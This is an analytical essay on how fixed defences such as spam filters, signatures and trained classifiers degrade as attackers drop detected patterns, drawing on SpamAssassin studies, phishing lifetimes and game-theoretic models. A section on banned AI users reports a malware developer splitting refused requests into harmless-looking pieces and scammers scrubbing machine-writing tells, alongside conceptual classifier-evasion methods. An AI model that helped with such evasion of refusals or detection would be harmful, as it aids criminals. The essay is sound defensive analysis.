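# How long fixed defences keep working when attackers abandon detected attack patterns

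## What is a fixed countermeasure, and what does it mean to abandon an attack pattern?

Spam filters, antivirus scanners, intrusion detection systems and the checks that companies put around language models are all based partly on records of past attacks. Someone collects examples of an attack, works out what they have in common, and builds a check that blocks later messages, files or requests of the same kind. Such a check is a *fixed countermeasure* if nobody changes it once it is in use. Attackers can change what they send, and they have a reason to do so once a check starts blocking them.

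An invented but ordinary case will serve to introduce the terms. Spammers who sell Viagra know that many filters block the word, so they write V1agra or Vi@gra, which people can still read. The operator of a mail service responds with a rule. It matches a V, then i, 1 or !, then a, @ or 4, then "gr", then a, @ or 4 again, which covers twenty-six misspellings once the operator exempts the correct spelling. In its first week the rule matches 3,000 messages a day. By the second month it matches forty a day, and after half a year none at all. Nobody has touched the rule in the meantime. (How often real spammers behave like this is a matter for measurement, and archives of old spam make some measurement possible.)

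### Signatures, scored rules and classifiers

The operator's rule is a *signature*, which flags any input that contains a specified feature of a known attack. The feature could also be a run of bytes in a program file or an odd sequence of network packets. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) described this as the traditional way to build an intrusion detection system, with an expert writing down what normal behaviour and intrusions look like. They noted that it often fails on new intrusions.

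The twenty-six misspellings share an *attack pattern*, the features by which a countermeasure can recognise a set of attacks. Where one pattern ends and another begins depends on the countermeasure. "V.i.a.g.r.a" is a new pattern for the signature, although the seller and the pills are the same. It is still the old pattern for a check that measures something the dots don't affect. *Taming Evasions in Machine Learning Based Detection Pipelines*, a thesis that deals in part with comment spam on social media, proposes measuring how much a text repeats itself, which misspelling a word hardly changes.

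A single match is weak evidence, since a patient can also mistype a drug's name. Many filters therefore use scored rules: each match adds points, and the filter flags a message only when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5, and a misspelled drug name adds 2.5 points, a link to a website registered yesterday adds 2, and a subject line in capitals adds 1. A message with all three features scores 5.5 and is flagged, but a message with only two of them gets through. If a spammer drops the capitals and keeps the misspelling, the misspelling rule might still match thousands of messages that the filter no longer flags, so a high hit count doesn't prove that a rule is still useful.

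A *classifier*, in the broad sense, is anything that sorts inputs into harmful and harmless. A trained classifier gets its way of sorting from labelled examples instead of from an expert's list. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give the usual recipe. From a set of candidate functions, the training procedure picks the function *f* that minimises

Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λρ(f)

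where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ its true label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer, and ρ(f) a charge for complexity, weighted by λ, that keeps the function from merely memorising its examples. The sum runs over old data. It tells the operator something about next month's mail only on what statisticians call the stationarity assumption, that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. Attackers who control some of those inputs can easily break it, as Barreno and colleagues point out.

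"Fixed" means something slightly different for each kind of defence. A signature is fixed when its text stays the same. A scored filter is fixed when its rules, points and threshold all stay the same, so operators who adjust the points every month have a changing filter even if they write no new rules. A trained classifier is fixed when the function produced by training and the cut-off for flagging both stay the same, so a company that retrains every week does not have a fixed classifier, even if it always uses the same method. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of malware detection across more than a decade of Android apps, makes this distinction. It evaluates classifiers tested on later years' apps without any update separately from classifiers retrained on a growing stock of data. A defence can also change as a whole while its parts stay fixed, as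 when an antivirus product receives new signatures every day but each signature stays as its author wrote it.

There can be good reason to leave a defence fixed. A classifier that keeps learning from incoming data can adapt, but attackers write some of that data and can use it to corrupt the training. Barreno and colleagues (2006) called attacks on the training process causative, and attacks that only look for a trained system's mistakes exploratory. Causative attacks are no longer possible once training has ended for good. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the effort an attacker needs to degrade a system from the time a defender needs to notice and repair the damage. A fixed countermeasure can make the attacker's effort large, but its drawback is that any damage goes unrepaired.

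### What a filter's log leaves out

A filter can go wrong in two directions. A false negative is an attack that it passes, and a false positive is a legitimate input that it flags. Suppose the mail service has its staff label one day's mail by hand and compares their labels with what the whole filter did:

| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 3,800 | 200 | 4,000 |
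| Legitimate | 6 | 5,994 | 6,000 |

The *false negative rate* is the share of attacks that the filter misses, here 200 out of 4,000, or 5%. The *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate messages that it wrongly flags, 6 out of 6,000, or 0.1%. Because the two rates have different denominators, a change in what spammers send can greatly increase the false negative rate without changing the false positive rate.

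Nobody labels the mail by hand in normal operation, so the operator has a log of the 3,806 messages the filter flagged but no record of the 200 spam messages it missed. If half of the spam switches to a wording that the filter never catches, the filter flags 1,900 spam messages and misses 2,100, and the false negative rate rises from 5% to 52.5%. If half of the spam stops coming instead, the filter flags 1,900 and misses 100, and the rate stays at 5%. The log has 1,906 entries in both cases. Total mail would differ, at 10,000 messages in the first case and 8,000 in the second, but mail volume also changes for many other reasons.

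### Four readings of a falling hit count

For the misspelling rule and its zero there are four stories to choose from. The spammers may have changed their pattern: they sell the same pills to the same people, but put dots between the letters or hide the name in a picture. They may have changed their target, and be sending the very same V1agra messages to customers of another mail service that has no such rule. They may have quit, because the police seized their servers or because the pills stopped selling. Or the spammers are different people. The old ones drifted away, and newcomers with other habits, who never misspelled anything, took over the trade. (Newcomers on their own lower only the rule's share of all spam. The count itself falls when they replace the old hands.)

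*Measuring the Speed of the Red Queen's Race*, a 2018 talk at the Black Hat security conference about how fast malware changes, attributes drift in malware to attackers retiring old campaigns, starting new ones and modifying existing ones. These match three of the four stories. The talk leaves out the fourth, a change of target, perhaps because an analyst who pools samples from many victims would hardly notice an attacker moving from one to another.

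Telling these explanations apart takes evidence from outside the log. If staff read a sample of the mail that got through and find links to the same pill shops, the spammers have probably changed their pattern. A change of target would show up in another service's records. A changed pattern and a changed population are the hardest to tell apart, because both put new wording into the same inboxes. Separating them requires evidence that ties messages to senders, such as a payment account or a set of sending machines. These inferences hold only if the rule still examines the mail. If the operator has since put a list of blocked senders in front of the rule, the hits can vanish while the spammers carry on as before.

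### Abandonment and decline

*Abandonment* is a lasting fall in the use of an attack pattern because defenders detect it. A fall for any other reason is *decline*. Because the distinction depends on the cause, each of the four stories can be either one. Switching to dotted spelling is abandonment if the spammer does it because the filter blocks V1agra, but not if a new mailing program inserts the dots by default. Quitting counts as abandonment if blocked mail made the business unprofitable, and as decline if the spammer went to prison for tax fraud. Even a change of population can be abandonment. If beginners never take up misspelling because everyone they learn from tells them it no longer works, detection has caused the fall even though no individual spammer changed a habit.

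This definition is harder to apply when attackers change targets. If spammers move to other email services, the misspellings disappear from the service with the rule but may be as common as ever across email as a whole. Anyone claiming that attackers abandoned a pattern therefore has to specify where and for how long, since a spammer who stops using a trick for a month and then returns to it hasn't abandoned it.

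The hardest part is showing that attackers dropped a pattern because it was detected. Calling a fall abandonment means claiming that it would not have happened, or not so soon, without the countermeasure, and nobody can observe the same spammers without the rule. The nearest substitute is to compare similar services. If misspellings disappear within weeks at a service that introduced the rule but persist at one that didn't, detection is the likely cause. If they disappear from both at once, a decline for other reasons looks more plausible, but detection could still be the cause, because spammers who write one message for everybody may drop a pattern everywhere as soon as the largest service blocks it.

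### Concept drift and adversarial drift

Researchers who work on trained classifiers approach the same events from the side of the data. *Concept drift* is any change over time in the data that a classifier receives, whatever the cause. *Learn to Adapt* (2022), a paper on detecting such changes in security data, writes it as a change in the joint probability

P_t(X, y) = P_t(X) × P_t(y|X)

where X stands for the features of an input, y for its label and t for the time. Either factor can move. P_t(X) is how common inputs of each sort are, and a change in it goes by the name of virtual drift. P_t(y|X) is the chance that an input with given features is an attack, and a change there is real drift.

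A spammer's switch usually produces both virtual and real drift. When V1agra disappears, P_t(X) changes, but any message that did contain the word would still be spam, so this drift is virtual. Now suppose the phrase "discount tablets" used to appear in ten legitimate messages a day and no spam, and spammers start sending ninety messages a day that contain it. The chance that a message with that phrase is spam rises from 0 to 0.9, which is real drift. Virtual drift can also harm a fixed filter. The filter's false negative rate is an average over the attacks that arrive, so it rises when attacks become more common in a region where the filter was already weak, even if no feature has changed its meaning.

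*Adversarial drift* is the part of concept drift that the classifier causes. The idea goes back at least to the exploratory attacks described by Barreno and colleagues in 2006. An attacker probes a trained system to find intrusions that it lets through, then sends those intrusions, so what arrives next depends on the system. *Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) gave it the name that later researchers adopted. Baqazi's course slides on that paper explain the term as changes that adversaries design to evade the classifier immediately or to make later evasion easier. The slides also use a broader term, *population drift*, for any change between two dates in the probability of encountering a given instance.

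Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, explain most explicitly how adversarial drift differs from other drift. Only the malicious inputs change, and they change in ways that depend on the classifier in use and are meant to defeat it. They simulate this with an attack algorithm that can submit inputs and see only whether the classifier accepts them. The algorithm starts from one sample and submits variations at growing distances from it. It keeps the variations that the classifier accepts as legitimate, then blends and perturbs them to produce a large, varied batch of new attacks. A different classifier would have accepted different variations, which would have produced a different batch. Sethi and Kantardzic conclude that a classifier's designer has some control over how attacks will drift. For example, checking spelling encourages attackers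 to change their spellings, and checking sending machines encourages them to switch machines. Their evidence is a simulation with a systematic attacker, so it shows that drift can depend on the classifier in this way, but not how much of the drift in real mail or malware does.

Definitions of adversarial drift differ. Sethi and Kantardzic count a change as adversarial drift only if it makes the classifier perform worse. This excludes the spammer who moves his V1agra messages to another mail service, because the rule made him leave but may be just as accurate on the mail that still arrives. The broader definition, which considers only the cause of a change, includes him. *Learn to Adapt* instead uses the term for samples that an adversary injects to fool the program that watches for drift.

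Whether a security team should keep an old rule can depend on why attacks drifted away from the pattern it detects. *Machine Learning for Security in Hostile Environments*, a doctoral thesis, treats active avoidance of detection as inherent in security work, and anyone who shares that view will suspect that a rule with no hits helped cause the drift. Suppose the mail service's misspelling rule has had no hits for half a year, and two engineers disagree about whether to delete it. One thinks the rule is obsolete because spammers have found better tricks and wouldn't go back to V1agra even if it were removed. She wants to delete it, since it takes up computing time and can now only flag innocent typing errors. The other believes the rule still deters spammers, who stopped because of it and would start again within days of its removal.

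Both engineers are looking at the same log. The false negative rate can't settle their argument, because no messages of the kind the rule targets arrive, so the rate is zero divided by zero. The rule misses all the spam that does arrive, but both engineers already knew that. They may both be right, about different people. Practised spammers may have abandoned the pattern for good, while V1agra would still be the easiest thing for a beginner with an old mailing kit to try.

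## Do attackers drop a pattern once it is detected?

Three linked studies ran SpamAssassin over several years of collected spam and counted how often each of its rules matched each month. SpamAssassin is an open-source filter that adds up points for the rules a message matches and, by default, flags the message at 5 points. Most of the rules look for a single technique used to construct spam, such as an impossible date or a subject line in capitals, so a rule's matches show roughly how popular that technique was. The last of the studies came out in 2010, so their evidence is old.

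### Counting extinct techniques

Pu and Webb published the first, *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, in 2006. They tracked 495 rules and sorted the resulting curves into three groups. They called a technique extinct if its share of all spam fell to or near zero during the study, and co-existing if its share stayed steady to the end even though the filter could recognise it. They called curves complex if they swung widely or mixed both trends.

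In 2008 Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the exercise on 169,274 messages that had reached South African mail servers. About 101,000 came from one person's server between July 2003 and July 2007, and the rest from a system with some 3,000 school users. They set their counts beside those of the earlier study:

| | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 236 (48%) | 316 (51%) |
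| Co-existing | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| Complex | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

So about half the techniques died out in both studies. That agreement is softer than it looks. Pu and Webb never published their sorting procedure, and Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own. Let f(s, n) be the share of month n's spam that matches rule s, and M the last month. They add up the swings from month to month,

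c(s) = Σ |f(s, n) − f(s, n+1)|

and call the technique complex if the total passes a cut-off, which they chose after looking at the results. Every other technique gets a score

e(s) = Σ b(s, n) / (M − n + 1)²

where b is 10 for a month in which the rule matched between a tenth and four-fifths of the spam, 5 for a smaller share, 1 for a larger one, and −10 for a month with no match at all. No match in the final month costs 1,000. A positive score means co-existence, and anything else means extinction.

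The division gives the last month full weight, the month before it a quarter, and the month before that a ninth. All the earlier months together weigh less than 0.65, so they can never make up for a final month without matches. A rule that matches a single message in each of the last two months is classed as co-existing, because it scores 5 + 1.25 for those months and can lose at most 3.95 on all the others. A rule that never matched anything counts as extinct, although its technique may never have appeared in that mail.

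A technique could also be missing from a month by chance, because the collection averaged only 3,385 messages a month. A technique found in one spam message out of 10,000 would be missing from about 71% of months that size. With Pu and Webb's 38,889 messages a month, it would be missing from about 2%. Irwin and Friedman call the comparison severely limited. They also note that only 383 of the 795 rules in the older version of SpamAssassin were still in the newer one.

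The studies have a bigger gap on the question of abandonment. Each ran a single version of the filter and did not compare a technique's curve with the date its rule appeared, so the technique could already have been declining when the rule was written.

### Six filters and twelve years of spam

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases, dating from October 2002 to June 2009, on the same 2,223,353 messages. Bruce Guenter had collected these since 1998 at trap addresses, which exist only to receive spam. The researchers switched off the rules that consult outside blocklists because old copies of those lists aren't always available.

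The rulesets changed quickly. Developers kept only 308 of the 2002 release's 655 rules in the release of July 2003, nine months later. To track newly detected techniques, Guerra and colleagues calculated the average number of each release's new rules that a message matched. For five of the six releases, this average peaked in the year of the release and then fell. The exception was the 2009 release, which spammers had only eight months to react to before the data ended. The researchers take the falls as a sign that spammers notice when filters detect a technique and at least rely on it less.

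They plot those falls without giving values, but they report numbers for a second comparison, which identified the release with the most matching rules for each message. The January 2007 release had the most matching rules for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

They also list individual techniques with their share of spam before and after the release of the rule that detects them. (The paper prints 23% as 0.23 under the heading "percentage", but its charts use the same scale and its text reads 0.65 there as 65%.) Some of the largest falls and rises were these:

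| Technique | Rule released | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty message identifier in the style of Outlook | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Sender's address ends in numbers | 2002 | 19% | 6% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Numeric address in the sending machine's greeting | 2007 | 2% | 9% |
| Drug names in the sender's name | 2009 | 1% | 8% |
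| No domain name in the sending machine's greeting | 2009 | 3% | 9% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |

Most techniques became rarer after the release, but a minority persisted or spread. Five of the ten growing techniques the paper lists involve the greeting a machine sends when it connects to deliver mail. Over the same years, spammers were moving to botnets (networks of hijacked computers), and a hijacked home computer is less likely to send a correct greeting than a proper mail server. The growth may therefore be due more to the change in machines than to any response to the filter.

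Guerra and colleagues recorded which of the six releases caught each message, and a clustering algorithm found four groups of messages with similar results. Each cell below gives the share of a group that a release flagged as spam.

| Group | Share of all spam | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic spam | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Main kind from about 2004 | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
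| Grew from 2007 | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Hard for every release | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |

Every release caught most of the classic spam, which the researchers guess consists of messages that mention "Viagra" or "pill" with no disguise. It became less common after 2004 but still made up about 20% of spam at the end of the study. The kind that took over around 2004 is stronger evidence against the idea that spammers drop what filters detect. The 2007 release of this widely used filter caught practically all of it, yet it was still almost half of the traffic in 2010, although individual tricks within the group may have come and gone.

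### Did detection cause the fall?

Developers write rules for the kinds of spam they see often. Guerra and colleagues found that a kind of spam tended to get its own rules only after it had passed about 10% of the total. Suppose that spammers ignore filters entirely, and that each technique grows for a year and fades over the next. A developer who waits until a technique reaches 10% will often write the rule when the technique is near its peak. The rule's hits will then fall, just as they would if spammers had dropped the technique because of the rule.

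Every release except the oldest did best on spam from the year before it appeared. Developers had built each release from that year's spam, so an unpublished ruleset built the same way would have had the same peak. The peak is therefore weak evidence that spammers begin to drop their techniques as soon as a release is out, though Guerra and colleagues call it a clear indication.

The steep drop between 2006 and 2007 may reflect a change in how the spam was collected. Wang, Irani and Pu's *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* used a later and larger copy of Guenter's archive, with 5.1 million messages up to 2013. It reports that the archive's volume spiked in 2006 because one of the traps had a wild-card address that drew more and more spam. Guenter disabled the address after 2006 because most of the mail it caught duplicated other messages. If that mail used certain techniques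 more often than the rest of the archive did, their share would have fallen in 2007 even if spammers had changed nothing.

Around 2003, many spammers used HTML, the formatting code of web pages, to hide words from filters. The decline of this trick is a favourite example of attackers abandoning a detected pattern, but it began at the end of 2003, before the SpamAssassin rules against the trick appeared in the 2004 release. Pu and Webb attributed the decline to detection, and Guerra and colleagues agreed, citing the 2004 rules. Other filters may have caught the trick earlier, and spammers could have seen SpamAssassin's rules before the release because its developers work in public.

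That openness made a small but better test possible. In 2005, while the developers were debating whether to keep their rules secret, jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) tracked one rule's hits in the project's own mail. The rule, which looks for an odd format in the markers that separate the parts of a message, matched 17.46% of the spam collection and no legitimate mail. Its code became public on 16 May 2004 and was included in an official release in mid-September. Hits should have dropped from late May if spammers watched the code, or from September if they watched only the releases. Hits stayed about level for the first four months. They declined a little more after the release, but very slowly, and in May 2005 the rule still matched a good portion of the spam.

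This test covers only one rule, which the developer chose to show that a successful rule can last. Still, unlike the larger studies, it separates the date the rule was written from the date ordinary mail servers began using it, and it finds that the release had only a small effect. The spam studies give good evidence that most detected techniques became rarer, but much weaker evidence that detection was the reason. The share of techniques that spammers actually abandoned could be well below the 48% or 51% that went extinct.

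Some declines are also temporary. Wang and colleagues found that the share of spam containing HTML pages peaked in 2003, 2007 and 2009, and the share containing links peaked in 2004, 2008 and 2012. Both had a low point in 2006, so someone whose data ended that year could have concluded that spammers were abandoning both techniques.

### Sullivan's case that spam hardly changes

Terry Sullivan argued in 2004 that the idea that spammers constantly change their tactics was a myth. His data came from one man, Juntunen, who had kept all the spam he received since late 2000, some 12,000 messages, and had run it through SpamAssassin with the default rules. (Guerra and colleagues put the dataset at 2,500 messages, so Sullivan may have analysed only part of it.) Sullivan used principal component analysis, which combines many overlapping measurements into a few that preserve as much of the variation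 between messages as possible. Two combined measures preserved 86% of the variation, with 70% in one that did not change over time and 16% in one that did. Sullivan concluded that spam evolves slowly.

Montanaro (2004), writing on the mailing list of another filter, SpamBayes, was not persuaded. Capturing 86% of the variation between messages does not mean catching 86% of the spam, and he thought an effective filter had to catch more than 99%. He also listed what spammers had clearly been forced to do: move from host to host, infect other people's machines, disguise key words, pad messages with random words, and reduce the sales pitch to a link.

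Both men can be right, because two spam messages from different years may share most of their features and differ only in the two or three that decide whether the total reaches 5 points. A fixed filter could then fail badly on spam that has barely changed by Sullivan's measure. His measure is also biased towards stability, because it was built from SpamAssassin's rules and doesn't record tricks that have no rule. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, an unreviewed student project, found that the filter's effectiveness did not change substantially over two years while both the filter and the spam evolved, which is consistent with either view.

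### Why detected techniques persist

Guerra and colleagues think their data show several generations of spammers at work at once. Of the spam from 2010, 60% matched the 2009 release best, more than 15% matched the 2007 release best, and much of the rest matched even older releases best. Some senders adopt new techniques early, while others keep using old ones, either because their bulk-mail software is old or because they believe the old techniques still work. A single average for how fast spammers react hides this variation. If half of the users of a trick drop it within a month and the other half never do, the curve falls to 50% and stays there.

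Old software matters because many senders rely on other people's programs to build their messages. The jmason.ie post speculates that many spammers used pirated copies of mailing programs and so couldn't get the updated versions. Anything odd in how such a program formats a message would then stay in their spam, even if filters detected it. Criminals who use fake login pages to steal passwords, a practice called phishing, also share tools. They often assemble the pages from phishing kits, which are ready-made packages that copy a real company's site. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) cites an earlier study by Han and colleagues that observed 643 kits used by more than 470 attackers. The kits were active for less than ten days. Copies of a kit can still share features, and researchers have used uncommon file names to fingerprint kits and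 sort them into families.

Spammers may not know that a pattern has been detected. With a scored filter, their messages may trip a rule for years and still get through. When a message is caught, the sender usually can't tell which rule was responsible, and may not learn that it was caught at all. A spammer who never notices the rule won't consider whether changing technique is worth the effort. The loss may also be small. According to the jmason.ie post, SpamAssassin was probably not a big target compared with the pool of gullible people behind AOL's filters.

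### How long addresses and files last

Attackers can replace indicators much faster. An indicator is a detail that identifies a particular attack, such as a web address, a server or the hash of a malicious file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so changing a single byte of the file changes the hash. *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) estimates that an attacker can get around a blocked hash in under an hour by recompiling the program, and around a blocked server in a day or two by renting another. Attackers could keep using the same file for far longer if nobody is blocking it.

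*7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured how long phishing pages stay up. The study used 286,237 addresses from a feed of reported phishing, each revisited automatically every half-hour over five months. The median page lasted 5.46 hours after it was reported, and the mean was 54 hours because a minority stayed up for weeks. Pages imitating the US Postal Service had a median of 1.76 hours, against 8.68 for those imitating Facebook. An older study, *Sunrise to Sunset* by Oest and colleagues, measured attacks from the first victim's visit to the last. The average attack ran for 21 hours and was detected nine hours in.

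Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist built into Chrome, Safari and Firefox, detected only 18.4% of these pages' addresses, and took 4.5 days on average. Lee and colleagues found that 83.93% of the pages were already down before it detected them, so its warnings can't have ended those. But every page reached the researchers through a feed of reports, so somebody had detected it, and a hosting company or a registrar (a firm that sells domain names) might have taken it down in response.

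*INFERMAL* (2025) comes closer to an experiment. The researchers reported 768 phishing domains to 22 registrars and compared them with domains they had not reported. The reported domains stayed up for 70 minutes on average and the others for 61, so reporting appeared to make no difference. But the registrars may subscribe to abuse feeds, and other people may have complained at the same time, so the "unreported" domains may have been reported by someone else. A clean comparison would need attacks that only the researcher has detected, and those are very hard to find.

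Domains can last much longer than pages. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found an average of 11.5 days between the detection of a phishing domain and its removal from the register. For squatted domains, whose names resemble a real company's, the average was 23 days. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025), on text-message scams, gives a median domain lifetime of 118 days, partly because scammers re-register the same names and keep abusing them. Much of the spread between minutes and months comes from differences in what is measured. A page may stop responding long before anyone deregisters its domain, and a domain can host many pages.

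Lee and colleagues also report that pages whose appearance changed more than a hundred times had a median life of 17 days, compared with 1.93 hours for pages that hardly changed. They take this as evidence that altering a page prolongs its life, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because pages that survive for other reasons have more time to change. A program that checks every half-hour sees a page only about four times in two hours, so it could not record a hundred changes in that time. Their case of a campaign against Instagram users is better evidence of evasion, because the attackers switched the addresses behind their links nine times within 24 hours.

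A rule that blocks one address thus soon stops working, while a rule that matches how phishers habitually build their attacks can work for years. An attack can also continue after a page disappears, since the phisher can put the same kit on a new domain the same afternoon. Old rules can also cause harm. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) looked up 50 websites that earlier datasets had recorded as malicious or as spam and found that nearly all of them are now benign. A filter that still blocks such addresses will produce mostly false positives.

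### What banned users did next

Companies that offer language models can close the accounts of users they catch misusing the models, and a few of their reports describe what happened afterwards. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) brings the number of networks the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024 to more than 40. It describes some operators who came back and others who went elsewhere. "Stop News", an influence operation probably of Russian origin, returned to ChatGPT and used it to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI had banned another operation, "A2Z", in 2024. In 2025 its competitor Anthropic exposed an influence operation on its own service, which OpenAI linked to the actor behind A2Z.

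In other cases in the report, attackers changed their pattern. One scam network asked the model to remove the long dashes from its text, or removed them by hand. People online had been discussing these dashes for months as a sign of machine writing, and the scammers had evidently noticed. The model refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's outright requests for malicious code. He mostly asked instead for harmless-looking pieces that he could assemble elsewhere. As far as OpenAI's investigators could tell, he got nothing that he couldn't have found in public sources.

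A refusal may also fail to stop a plan. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI then banned the account, so the case shows what the user did after a refusal but not after a ban. The reports also mentioned that the wider operation ran AI models on its own machines, which a provider cannot block by closing an account.

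These cases are selected, because a company can write only about operations that its investigators found, and they recognise a returning user only if something ties the new account to the old one. Reports therefore miss both users who gave up after a ban and those who came back and hid well. Moves to other services are even harder to see. In 2025 OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that had been looking into automating their phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but it could not confirm whether they ever did. The A2Z link became known only because Anthropic had published enough detail for OpenAI to recognise the actor.

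## When does changing the pattern pay for the attacker?

Some spammers dropped their tricks and others kept using them for years, and both groups may have been doing what paid best. A spammer whose messages no longer get through can keep the old pattern and earn less, or pay for a new one.

Let N be the number of attacks he sends a day and v what he earns from each one that succeeds. Defenders block a share b_old of attacks with the old pattern, now that they detect it, and would at first block a smaller share b_new of attacks with a new one. K is the switching cost, and T is the number of days before defenders detect the new pattern too. During those days the new pattern brings in N × v × (b_old − b_new) more per day than the old one, so switching pays if

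K < T × N × v × (b_old − b_new)

A hypothetical spammer sends 1,000,000 messages a day and earns $0.0002 from each one that arrives. The filter blocks 10% of them, so he makes $180 a day. When the operator adds a rule that raises blocking to 90%, his income falls to $20 a day. A new pattern that brings blocking back down to 10% would earn him an extra $160 a day, or $1,600 if it lasts ten days and $800 if it lasts five. If he needs a $1,200 mailing program to produce that pattern, buying it is worthwhile if the pattern lasts ten days but not if it lasts five.

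This assumes that the new message sells as well as the old one, but disguising a message can easily make it less effective. If people find the new wording odd and v drops to $0.00015, the new pattern earns $135 a day instead of $180. It is then worth only $1,150 over ten days, so the $1,200 program no longer pays for itself.

### Staying, moving and quitting

The inequality compares switching only with staying, and the spammer has other choices. Suppose that sending costs him something each day, and that a smaller mail service with a weaker filter would take 600,000 of his messages a day and block 30% of them. He would earn $84 a day there, after spending $100 on a new list of addresses. Suppose also that he can work on only one service at a time. This is what each choice would leave him after ten days:

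| Switching cost | Sending cost per day | Switch | Stay | Move | Quit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $5 | $1,350 | $150 | $690 | $0 | Switch |
| $1,200 | $5 | $550 | $150 | $690 | $0 | Move |
| $2,000 | $5 | −$250 | $150 | No other service | $0 | Stay |
| $2,000 | $30 | −$500 | −$100 | No other service | $0 | Quit |

In the second row, the attacker leaves even though the inequality holds ($1,200 is less than $1,600). The old pattern disappears from the first service in every row except the third.

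The first service benefits just as much if the spammer moves as if he quits, but customers of the second service now receive 420,000 spam messages a day that they didn't receive before. That is still fewer than the 900,000 that used to reach customers of the first. Displacement will often be partial, because an attacker who knows his options starts with the target that pays best, and the next one pays less. It could be complete if many targets are equally good. A2Z's apparent move may not have been a move, since its operators could have been using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models all along.

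When a spammer sends everyone the same message, the amount he loses to a filtering rule depends on how many of his recipients it covers. If the service with the rule has only 10% of his recipients, the rule costs him $16 a day. Over the ten days a new pattern lasts, that comes to $160, so even a $400 switch isn't worth making. The small service can keep catching the old pattern for years because nobody bothers to evade it. If a service with half of his recipients adopts the same rule, he loses $80 a day, or $800 over ten days. The $400 switch then pays, and the old pattern disappears from the small service as well. This fits the SpamAssassin developer's remark that his filter was a minor target next to AOL's.

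Real figures for v are rare, but researchers at UC San Diego and UC Berkeley obtained one by taking over a small part of the Storm botnet and sending its customers to harmless copies of the advertised shops. According to a project page at ICIR, a networking research centre in Berkeley, 347 million pharmacy messages led to 28 attempted purchases, about one per 12.5 million messages. CircleID puts those sales at just over $2,700 in 26 days, and the whole botnet's revenue at about $7,000 a day from just under 900 million messages.

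That comes to about $0.000008 per message sent, so someone sending a million messages a day would take in less than $8 and could hardly justify paying for a new pattern. A rule that halved sales would cost the whole botnet $3,500 a day, so a replacement pattern that lasted ten days would be worth up to $35,000. These figures are revenue, before costs. CIO Insight's *Good and Bad News on Spam* quotes the researchers as suggesting that profit margins may be thin enough to make spammers sensitive to the details of how they run a campaign. With margins that thin, a spammer might quit rather than pay for a new pattern, even if a more profitable business would pay to recover the same loss.

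### Dalvi's game between spammer and filter

K is a single number in the inequality, but the cost of a new pattern depends on which changes would get a message past the filter. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) works this out for a common kind of spam filter by treating filtering as a game between two players.

The filter's operator may incur a loss for measuring a feature of a message. In the experiments, he gains 1 for each message the filter classifies correctly and loses 1 for each spam message it lets through. He loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it blocks, depending on the run. The spammer gains 20 for each spam message that gets through, and loses W_i(x_i, x_i′) when he changes feature i of a message from x_i to x_i′. This loss can represent effort, or the sales he misses because the changed message reads worse.

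The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each feature as separate evidence and gives it a score,

LO(x_i) = ln [P(x_i | spam) / P(x_i | legitimate)]

A word that is more common in spam scores above zero, and one that is more common in legitimate mail scores below it. The filter adds up the scores, allows for how common spam is overall, and flags the message if the total passes a threshold. Call the excess over the threshold gap(x). The spammer's best change is the cheapest one that removes the excess:

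minimise Σ W_i(x_i, x_i′) subject to Σ [LO(x_i) − LO(x_i′)] ≥ gap(x)

In an invented example, a message exceeds the threshold by 4, and the spammer can add words at a cost of 1 each. Adding "syntax" would lower the total by 2.5, "seminar" by 1.8 and "deadline" by 0.9. He adds the first two, which lower it by 4.3 at a cost of 2. He gains from this because getting through is worth 20 to him. If a message needed 25 extra words, he would leave it unchanged. The reasoning is the same as in the switching inequality, except that he incurs W for every message but K only once per pattern.

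The operator can do the same calculation and adjust the filter. For any message x′ that arrives, the adjusted filter replaces the old probability of seeing it as spam with

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam)

where the sum runs over every spam message x that the spammer would send in the form x′. A pill advertisement containing "syntax" and "seminar" now looks suspicious because it is the cheapest disguise for many ordinary pill advertisements. The adjustment also works in the other direction. If a message looks like spam and a spammer could have disguised it cheaply, it is probably legitimate, because a spammer would have disguised it.

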